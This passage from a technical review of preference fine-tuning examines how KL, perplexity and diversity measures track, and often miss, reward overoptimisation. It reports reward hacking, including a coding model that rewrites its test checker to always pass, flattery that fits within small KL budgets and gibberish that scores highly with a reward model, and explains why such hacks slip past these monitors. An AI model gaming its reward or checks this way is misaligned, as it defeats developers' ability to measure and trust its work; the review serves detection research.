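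Collecting new comparisons partway through training also moves the peak. Suppose developers divide training into $k$ rounds and fit a new reward model to the current policy's answers at the start of each. Gao and colleagues calculate that this adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the final gold reward, provided that the coefficients stay the same and the distances $d$ add up across rounds. The peak distance would then grow $k$-fold, so the KL divergence at the peak would be four times as large with two rounds as with one. They did not test this, and they expected it to fail for very short rounds.

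### Why one KL limit does not suit every run

Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in quality. Best-of-n searches close to the reference model, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. PPO starts each step from the previous step's policy, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this movement doesn't affect quality, such as writing "do not" wherever the reference model would write "don't".

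When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. They concluded that KL is unsuitable for comparing the amount of optimisation across methods.

Even for a single method, results conflict on whether a KL limit carries over between model sizes. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same KL, which suggests that a limit might carry over from small models to large ones. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a training objective that rewards varied answers instead of closeness to a reference model, and found that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model overoptimised severely at KL values that caused no immediate collapse in the 1-billion or 6.9-billion versions. A developer who set the limit using only the smallest and largest models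 would have missed the failure at 2.8 billion.

Gao and colleagues found no sign that a KL penalty steers the policy towards safer ways of earning reward. With a stronger penalty, the policy stopped moving away from the starting model sooner, but its gold reward at any given distance was the same as without a penalty, so the effect resembled stopping the run early. The proxy reward at a given distance was higher, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

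*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides similar evidence from policies trained against an AI judge that gives its score without reasoning first. The researchers tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and found similar reward hacking at every weight when they evaluated the policies with a much larger judge.

### How much distance the preference data can support

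More comparisons should make a reward model more accurate and allow the policy to move further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived how much further. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they found that the attainable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

In this argument, optimisation is modelled as a search for the best answer in a large pool. If the answers' true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $m$ rewards exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$.

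The KL budget limits how many answers the search can choose among. Always returning the best of $e^K$ typical answers moves the policy about $K$ nats from the reference model, so the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The comparison data also limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and the developer has no information about any others. If a fraction $p$ of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.

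The lower of the two limits applies, so the budget should be about $\ln(1+2pM)$ nats. A smaller budget leaves possible gains unused, and a larger one only adds opportunities to exploit the proxy. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the budget by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats. For example, if $2pM$ goes from 1,000 to 10,000, the budget rises from 6.9 to 9.2 nats and the largest possible gain rises from 3.7 to 4.3 standard deviations, an increase of about 15% for ten times the labelling cost.

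The figure of 2.3 nats comes from the upper limit on the gain. Aouad and colleagues prove that a developer can achieve a gain that depends on $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$, which grows half as fast, by about 1.15 nats for ten times the data. The theory also doesn't determine the starting budget, because $p$ is a simplification that nobody has measured. In their mathematical model, quality levels off beyond the right budget because the proxy they construct makes the best possible use of the data. Real reward models use the data less well, so quality can fall in real runs.

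The test of the formula used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ in two settings with noisy labels. The results are strong evidence that the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root.

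The tests also measured the height of the peak but not the KL at which it occurred, so the advice on budgets is based on the theory. They used only best-of-n, with up to 8,192 candidates (about 8 nats), and policy tilting, which reweights answers sampled from the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Neither method trains a policy. Since RL uses much more KL for the same gain, a developer who applied these budgets directly to a PPO run would probably stop it too soon.

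### The same rise and fall in DPO

With DPO and similar methods, quality also declines once the model moves far enough from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. The win rate, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, peaked at an intermediate KL and fell beyond it. With weak constraints, the best checkpoint often came after training on only a quarter of the data.

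Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well as the RL formula. The good fit is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

The choice of loss affected how far models moved from the starting model. DPO always rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers, whereas IPO aims for a fixed gap. Models trained with IPO moved less under the same constraint, and the 6.9-billion-parameter one showed little or no overoptimisation. The smallest model moved furthest, and its performance declined almost immediately.

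Adding a length correction to the objective did not prevent the decline, although length was a likely cause because models trained with DPO tend to write longer and longer answers. The correction changed the win rate at each distance, making it worse at small distances, but quality still rose and then fell. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that length is only one of the features that these methods exploit. They also found that the implicit reward tracked length most closely in weaker models and under tighter KL budgets. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from the starting model, relies on the simplest features in the data. If so, a tight KL limit could encourage models to exploit length, which is one of the best-known forms of reward hacking.

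The DPO loss constrains only answers that appear in the comparisons, so a policy can move far from the reference model without changing its loss. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 45% each and answer C 10%. Raters split evenly between A and B, and nobody compared C with anything. The loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. A policy that gives A and B 1% each and C 98% therefore has the same loss as the reference model, and that loss is the lowest possible.

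In this example, KL shows that the new policy is 2.2 nats from the reference model, which the loss does not show. To measure this distance, the developer has to sample new answers from the policy, because DPO trains on stored ones. But the distance is the same whether C is an excellent answer or a terrible one.

### Rare answers with extreme rewards

KL is an average over the policy's answers, so a rare but serious hack may barely affect it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily low KL without any improvement in quality. Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

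For a high threshold $t$, the construction raises the total probability of all answers with a proxy reward above $t$ to $1/t$. These answers then contribute at least $t \times 1/t = 1$ to the average reward, however large $t$ is. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare they were under the reference model. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reference model's probability of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$, with a light tail, where it is $e^{-t}$.

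| Threshold $t$ | New share of extreme answers | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With a heavy tail, the same gain in reward requires less KL divergence as the hack becomes rarer and more extreme. In the last row, 999 in 1,000 answers are ordinary and the KL divergence is almost zero.

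Current reward models probably do not behave this way. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, and most of the distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would move the model 13 nats from the starting model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it does not rule out more exploitable ones.

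Light tails alone do not make KL a reliable safeguard. Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing the KL penalty leads to ever higher quality if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but real errors do not seem to be independent. In their counterexample, the proxy scores very good and very bad answers correctly but makes large errors in both directions on ordinary ones. Although the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, its highest rewards go almost entirely to ordinary answers that it overrates, and strong optimisation brings no improvement. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the declines that Gao and colleagues observed.

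Laidlaw and colleagues propose a measure of distance that gives rare answers more weight, the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - 1$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. If a policy gives 1% of its probability to an answer that the reference model produces once in a billion times, that answer adds about 0.16 to the KL divergence and 100,000 to the chi-squared divergence.

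The measure also comes with a guarantee. If the proxy and true reward have correlation $r$ on the reference model's answers, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

with each gain in standard deviations of that reward on the reference model's answers. When the right-hand side is positive, the policy must be better than the reference model. For a correlation of 0.93, as in Wahi's five-answer example, and a proxy gain of two standard deviations, the guarantee holds as long as chi-squared is below about 30. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit drops to about 5.

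A developer could estimate $r$ from human ratings of the reference model's answers. Chi-squared is harder to estimate because it can depend mostly on answers too rare to appear in a sample of a few thousand. Like Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, the guarantee concerns only a fall below the reference model.

The chi-squared penalty has so far shown a small advantage over KL in language models. In the RLHF experiment, the best chi-squared penalty raised the true reward from the starting policy's 16.37 to 16.94, and the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The KL result varied by 0.27 between random seeds, more than the 0.13 difference between the penalties. Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurs in unpenalised training, but the researchers used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength.

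### What a stronger penalty prevents

A strong enough KL penalty stops reward hacking because it stops the policy from changing. Recent experiments show how much useful learning this can prevent. The experiments use tasks in which a program checks the answers, so they are not preference fine-tuning, but researchers can count the hacks exactly.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a flawed checker. The model could get full marks by redefining the checker's test function to always pass. They trained it under one system prompt, which told it to act as a programmer, and then measured its accuracy with proper tests.

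| Training method | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| RL without a penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| RL with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| RL with a KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated the hacking but also much of the improvement, and Zhao and colleagues say it worked largely by preventing useful change. The method in the last row penalises distance only when the model answers without the programmer prompt. It kept most of the gain, although accuracy varied by several points between runs and the exact ranking is uncertain. This suggests that which prompts developers limit KL on can matter as much as how strictly they limit it.

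A penalty can even preserve hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a simplified setting in which training, under some conditions, made hacks less common among accepted solutions than in the starting model. In one such case, raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 eliminated this reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty kept the policy at the starting model's mix of honest and hacked solutions, which had a larger share of hacks than training would otherwise have produced.

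### KL as a budget and as a detector

KL may not help detect reward hacking, because it can be the same for hacked and healthy policies. If the reference model does something with probability $p$, a policy that always does it, and is otherwise unchanged, is $\ln(1/p)$ nats away. For example, if the reference model opens 5% of its answers with flattery, a policy that always does so has moved 3.0 nats, the same distance as a policy that always correctly answers a certain kind of question that the reference model gets right 5% of the time.

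Even a very unusual hack fits within a typical KL budget. If the reference model does something once in 1,000 answers, a policy that does it every time need only diverge by 6.9 nats, and the RL run in the earlier example peaked at 55. Gao and colleagues warn of this danger when they say that a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

A low KL is somewhat reassuring when the reference model rarely hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that the KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change, so it guarantees little hacking only if both the KL and the reference model's rate of hacking are small. Both have to be very small, because if the reference model hacks once in 1,000 answers and the policy is 0.5 nats away, up to 13% of the policy's answers could be hacks.

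A training chart can still mislead when it shows KL alongside reward. In a well-tuned healthy run, the proxy reward climbs while the KL grows quickly at first and then slowly. A run that learns to flatter can produce the same two curves. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) uses the title term for failures during which every measurement in use looks normal, and recommends running trusted human evaluations alongside training to catch them.

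The KL calculation can be wrong. Bajaj describes a bug in how TRL, a widely used open-source training library, corrected its KL estimate. The code used an average over the whole answer instead of a separate value for each token. Training loss fell as usual, and nobody noticed the error until a contributor compared the code with the published specification. Developers can catch the simplest faults by checking that the reference model's KL from itself is zero and by checking best-of-n samples against the known formula.

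A fixed KL limit would also raise many false alarms. Without a KL penalty, KL keeps rising throughout training, so any long enough run crosses the limit, including good ones. A sudden jump is more informative because it can mean that training has become unstable or that the policy has collapsed onto strange text. Splitting KL into perplexity and entropy can help distinguish these cases.

KL is more useful for deciding when to run human evaluations. Because gold reward follows a smooth curve in $d$, a developer can space these evaluations evenly in $d$ instead of in training steps, for example at KL values of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats. Once earlier runs with the same method and a similar reward model have shown where quality peaks, the developer can concentrate evaluations around that distance. The developer should repeat the full series after changing the algorithm, the reward model or the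 amount of preference data, since any of these can move the peak.

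## What do perplexity and diversity add?

KL divergence rises both when a policy starts writing nonsense and when it settles on a few stock phrases. Perplexity and entropy distinguish these failures because they separately measure the two quantities whose difference is KL. Perplexity catches broken text well but often misses fluent hacks. Diversity measures can show that answers have become alike, but this also happens in healthy runs.

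### KL as cross-entropy minus entropy

The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms, so the definition of KL divergence splits into two sums:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \underbrace{-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;-\; \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y)\Big)}_{\text{entropy}}$$

Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that the reference model assigns to the policy's answers. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model equals this cross-entropy minus the policy's entropy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this identity to show that a KL penalty amounts to a bonus for entropy plus a reward for text that is likely under the reference model.

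The identity holds for whole answers, and dividing every term by the average answer length in tokens gives per-token values. Reference perplexity is the exponential of the per-token cross-entropy. Suppose the reference model has an entropy of 1.0 nat per token. The policy starts as a copy of it, so its cross-entropy is also 1.0 and its KL is zero. The table shows three made-up examples of how training could change these values.

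| | Entropy | Cross-entropy | KL | Reference perplexity | Policy's own perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Collapse onto stock phrases | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Nonsense | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Unfamiliar but repetitive answers | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

When a policy collapses into stock phrases, its perplexity under the reference model falls even as the policy moves away from that model, because stock phrases are very likely under it. A perplexity alarm needs a lower limit as well as an upper one to catch this. The collapse also looks mild when measured by KL alone. At 0.2 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a KL of 40 nats from the reference model, which can be normal for a healthy RL run.

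Neither limit flags the last row. Cross-entropy is KL plus entropy, so perplexity stays the same whenever entropy falls by as much as KL grows. Developers should therefore plot entropy next to perplexity.

The last column shows the policy's perplexity on its own answers, which is the exponential of its entropy. Some papers call this simply "perplexity". In the nonsense case, the policy's own perplexity hardly changes while reference perplexity rises sevenfold, so a developer who borrows a threshold should check which perplexity the threshold applies to.

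The identity can also be used to test the monitoring code. KL cannot be negative, so reference perplexity should never be lower than the policy's own perplexity, apart from sampling error. If it is, the code may be sampling answers at one temperature and calculating probabilities at another.

### Nonsense that reward models score highly

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to find meaningless text with a high reward. They used a fixed random table to swap each token the model wrote for another, then scored the scrambled result with a reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Before training, about 1% of the scrambled outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. After training, all 800 test outputs did, averaging 43.8 against GPT-5's 17.5. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence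 story about a girl and her dog, the scrambled output was a string of programming terms and fragments of several languages.

Random tokens scored only −3.4 on average, so the reward model does not generally score nonsense highly. The experiment also does not show that ordinary training would find these inputs, because the scrambling started the search far outside natural language and Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty.

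Reference perplexity should catch most text of this kind, but averaging over tokens can hide it. The outputs repeated the same strings many times, which makes the later tokens easy to predict. Suppose an answer has 100 unpredictable tokens at 8 nats each, followed by 1,900 repeated ones at 0.1 nats each. The average is about 0.5 nats and the perplexity is 1.6, the same as for the collapse onto stock phrases. The worst 100 consecutive tokens have a perplexity of about 3,000, so a developer can track the worst stretch of each answer as well as the average.

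The answers also have to be as long as those in training. In a variant of the attack, the first 1,792 tokens of an output scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored over 30. An evaluation with a shorter length limit would have missed the exploit.

### Fluent hacks and innocent changes

Fluent hacks barely affect perplexity because only a few tokens differ from an ordinary answer. If a policy adds a flattering 15-token sentence to an answer of about 300 tokens, and each added token is 1 nat more surprising than average, cross-entropy rises by 0.05 nats per token and perplexity by about 5%. Naming the wrong medicine might raise the surprisal of a single token from 0.5 to 3 nats, which increases the perplexity of a 300-token answer by less than 1%. Padding an answer with predictable sentences can even lower its perplexity.

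*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives an example of a persuasive error. A user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. The reward model gave a higher score to an answer that confidently described kleicha as porridge than to one that asked for more information. The reference model would not have assigned the wording of the porridge answer an unusually low probability.

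In the same work, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Chinese data with a basic version of PPO, and the policy learned patterns that earned abnormally high rewards. When reward and human evaluations diverged, several training curves shifted markedly, including KL and the policy's own perplexity. The researchers considered such curves useful for spotting serious deviations, but found it hard to tell which of two similar models was better.

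Reference perplexity also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with reward hacking.

| Change in the answers | Usual effect on reference perplexity |
|---|---|
| More code, or a rigid format such as JSON | Falls, because the syntax is predictable |
| Headings or tables that the reference model seldom writes | Rises where the new format begins |
| A different language | Rises or falls, depending on how well the reference model knows it |
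| Longer answers | Often falls, because later tokens have more context |
| Correct answers that the reference model rarely gives | Rises |

A change in the mix of answers can be enough to change perplexity. Suppose the cross-entropy is 0.4 nats per token for code and 1.2 for prose. If code grows from 20% to 50% of the tokens, perplexity falls from 2.8 to 2.2, although neither the code nor the prose has changed. Calculating perplexity separately for code, prose and each language avoids this false alarm.

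### Falling likelihood in DPO

In DPO, developers often watch the likelihood of the preferred answers in the dataset. This is the policy's probability for existing text, whereas reference perplexity is based on the reference model's probability for new text. The likelihood of the preferred answers often falls during training, even though the policy is trained on them.

This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose a preferred and a rejected answer both start with a log-probability of −100, and training lowers the preferred answer to −110 and the rejected one to −130. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, although the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less likely. The two answers often share much of their wording, so an update that makes the rejected answer less likely tends to make the preferred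 one less likely too.

Pal and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this problem and added a term to the loss to keep the preferred answer's likelihood up. Razin and colleagues (2025) studied where the lost probability goes and called its shift to unintended answers "likelihood displacement". The shift is harmful if the probability moves to bad answers, but harmless if it moves to equally good ones missing from the dataset. The likelihoods of the answers in the dataset don't show which has happened.

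Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether a falling likelihood is a bad sign. They trained models of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings of each. A separate reward model compared the trained policies' answers with those of other language models. The best policies usually gave preferred answers a middling likelihood, and a curve fitted the relationship with about 25% less error than a straight line. Policies with a higher likelihood recalled facts better, while those with a slightly lower likelihood tended to have more varied answers and a better win rate.

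Keeping the likelihood as high as possible is therefore the wrong goal, at least by this measure of quality. But the win rates came from a reward model, so the result could partly reflect that model's errors.

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that the likelihood has fallen too far, one of which is a reversal in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position, and the one from the preferred answer starts with a probability of 0.8. As training lowers that probability to 0.5 and then 0.2, entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.69 nats and falls back to 0.50. The reversal happens when other tokens overtake the preferred one. With DPO and IPO, the win rate often began to fall at the same point.

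With the hinge loss, by contrast, entropy kept rising as the win rate fell, so a developer who watched only for falling entropy would have missed the problem. The warning sign was a drop in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. When that total drops, the policy samples unlikely tokens more often, which can make it mix languages.

### Measuring diversity

Diversity measures differ in whether they look at probabilities, wording or meaning.

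| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Average the entropy of the next-token distribution over all positions in the policy's answers | Different wordings of one idea count as variety |
| Distinct n-grams | Divide the number of different n-word sequences by the total number of sequences | New vocabulary can hide repeated content |
| Embedding spread | Convert each answer to a vector that represents its meaning, and average the cosine distance between pairs | Nonsense can look very diverse |
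| Collision probability | Estimate the chance that two independent answers are the same, or their average similarity | The result depends on what counts as similar |

Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, as in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025). It takes little extra compute because training already calculates these probabilities. The other measures need several complete answers. Counts of distinct n-grams also need a correction for length, since longer texts repeat more words. The usual correction divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected if the words were drawn at random.

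Collision probability is easy to interpret because its inverse is an effective number of answers. If a policy gives four answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the collision probability is 0.52, which is about 1.9 effective answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) proves that the collision probabilities of two models differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. If the policy is 0.04 nats per answer from the reference model, their collision probabilities differ by at most 0.2. Once the divergence reaches 1 nat, the bound allows any change. RL runs usually go far beyond that, so a developer has to measure diversity separately.

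Diversity can be measured within a prompt, by comparing several answers to the same prompt, or across prompts, by comparing answers to different ones. A policy that always gives the same tailored answer to a given prompt has no diversity within prompts but plenty across them. Flattery and similar hacks raise the reward on almost any prompt, so they should mainly reduce diversity across prompts. But a shared opening sentence changes average diversity very little if the rest of each answer is about a different topic.

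### Why entropy can stay constant while answers converge

Entropy combines variety in what the policy says with variety in how it says it. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates the two for correct solutions to mathematics problems. If $Z$ is the main idea of an answer $Y$, then

$$H(Y) = H(Z) + H(Y\mid Z)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy over ideas, and the second is the average entropy over wordings of the same idea. A policy with four equally likely ideas and four equally likely wordings of each has an entropy of $\ln 4 + \ln 4 = 2.77$ nats. A policy with one idea and 16 equally likely wordings has an entropy of $0 + \ln 16$, also 2.77 nats. Training could therefore eliminate three of the four ideas without changing the entropy, if the number of wordings of the remaining idea rose from four to 16.

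Image generators provide an extreme case of entropy failing to track diversity. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that produce a picture by repeatedly adjusting a noisy image. A preset schedule determines how much random noise enters at each step, and this amount alone determines the step's entropy. Training changes only the image around which the noise varies, so entropy stayed constant while the finished pictures became more alike. Language models have no such schedule, so their entropy can change, but it does not necessarily track the variety that users notice.

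A model's wording can become more varied while its outputs become more similar in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. On story prompts, the length-corrected count of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 in the pretrained model to 0.80 in one of the final models, while embedding spread, which reflects differences in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

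Nonsense can raise embedding spread too. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), researchers trained models to produce more diverse text. The outputs of separate runs moved further apart in embedding space, largely because each run repeated its own meaningless tokens. Either a rise or a fall in embedding spread can therefore signal a problem, as with perplexity.

### When diversity falls

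Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early experiment on this question. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, RLHF with PPO reduced diversity within and across prompts on a summarisation task, but made no meaningful difference to diversity on instruction following. Later researchers often treated diversity loss as an effect of the preference training stage.

Karouzos and colleagues showed more recently that diversity can be lost earlier. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured embedding spread after each training stage. The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 both went through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), DPO and then RL, but with different data. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

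| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Training on the answers of only two other models had already removed most of Think's diversity before DPO began. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model but regained some diversity by learning from a broader set of sources, so DPO had more to remove. A guardrail that compares the policy with the model at the start of DPO would show little change in Think, although its answers were already very similar to one another.

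These losses did not mean the answers were getting worse. An AI judge preferred stories from both final versions to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Models that went straight from pretraining to RL kept 93% of their diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, while Think solved 93%.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. If half of a model's answers are wrong in different ways, correcting them makes the answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues removed this effect by measuring diversity only among correct answers. By that measure, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on one set of coding problems. A developer can do the same wherever a program can check the answers. For most preference tasks, a person or an AI judge would have to decide which answers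 are good, and their errors would affect the diversity measurement.

Narrowing is more worrying on questions the policy still gets wrong. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that RL reduced the variety of answers even on problems the model had not yet solved. The researchers attribute this to spillover from solved problems, where concentrating on one answer is useful. Karouzos and colleagues saw a related effect on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than using a single answer, because the models converged on the misconception.

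More diversity is not always better either. Skobelev and colleagues compared four language models with human survey respondents and programmers. Most of the models gave less varied answers than the survey respondents, but on programming tasks some gave more varied answers than the programmers. A sensible limit therefore depends on how much variety the task needs.

### Why a perfect reward can still narrow the answers

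Diversity can fall even when the rewards are accurate, so a loss of diversity is not specific to reward hacking. Maximising average reward favours the best answer, however small its lead. If two answers have true rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, the policy with the highest average reward always gives the first. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to this objective and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing that pressure.

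The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how far the penalty helps. For two answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives answers $a$ and $b$ equally often, and $a$ has a reward 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy chooses $a$ about 7 times as often as $b$. With $\beta = 0.02$, it chooses $a$ about 150 times as often. Almost all of the variety can therefore disappear even when the reward contains no error.

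If the two answers have equal rewards, the formula preserves their original proportions. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that without a KL penalty, any split between the two answers is optimal, including one that never gives the second answer.

Chance can push the policy towards such a split. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ideal update would preserve the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers, but real updates use a limited sample. Suppose two equally good answers each have a probability of 50%, and the sample contains, by chance, more of one. The update might change the split to 60:40 or, equally likely, to 40:60. The average probability of each answer is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.67 nats either way. Individual updates can raise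 entropy, but under the conditions of the paper's proof, entropy declines on average over many updates.

Human preferences can add to the narrowing. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators favour typical answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicted these preferences perfectly would still reward typical wording. Suppose all answers are equal in quality and typicality adds $\alpha\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ to the reward. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$. If $\alpha=\beta$, two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% under the reference policy end up at 69% and 31%.

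Lanchantin and colleagues asked a model to invent a person's first name, birthplace and occupation. A program could check the format exactly, and every output in the required format earned the same reward. Before being trained on this reward, the model already chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. DPO reduced diversity further, especially when the training pairs came from the current policy, whose answers became less varied as training continued. The policy had not exploited any error in the format check, but its lack of variety might still matter to the developer.

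How diversity is expected to change also depends on the training method. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that when a model repeatedly imitates its own correct solutions, one that is favoured early displaces the others. With GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, the proportions of correct solutions drift at random. DPO tends to even out the probabilities of preferred answers but does nothing to keep their ideas distinct. An entropy limit chosen for one training method may therefore not suit another.

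Diversity can still reveal a failure that scores for individual answers miss. Bajaj describes a policy that converges on a small set of answers while its reward improves and its KL levels off. Each answer scores well on its own, so the repetition is visible only when comparing several answers.

### Entropy collapses and surges in practice

Practitioners often watch token entropy for sudden changes. Most published examples come from RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers, so they are only indirect evidence about preference fine-tuning. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) lists "entropy collapses, then explodes" among the symptoms of a failing run and recommends checking entropy, the spread of rewards and answer length. When reward rises while the evaluation score falls, Verma instead recommends examining the parts of the reward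 and auditing the policy's behaviour.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes a clear case of low entropy accompanying a hack. The researchers trained a model on coding problems with a reward based on its own token entropy, without checking its solutions during training. In one run, accuracy peaked at 16.6% and then fell to 13.9%. Meanwhile, answers grew to about 8,100 tokens, near the length limit, and the entropy of whole answers approached zero. A KL penalty did not prevent such collapses. Some other settings produced very short answers instead, so whether answers grew or shrank was not a reliable sign of collapse.

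Entropy can also rise sharply at the onset of reward collapse, as *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found across two models and two datasets. The researchers then estimated which tokens would raise entropy in each update. Suppressing those tokens made training more stable, while suppressing the tokens that would lower entropy made it collapse sooner. This suggests that the rise in entropy contributed to the collapse and was not only a symptom of it.

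*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) links both collapses and surges in entropy to a technical fault. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the policy can calculate slightly different token probabilities, and entropy was often unusual when this mismatch was growing. When the reward collapses, the run is unstable, but the policy is not successfully hacking the reward. Developers should therefore check both the reward curve and the software before attributing unusual entropy to the reward model.

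### Missing evidence on detection rates

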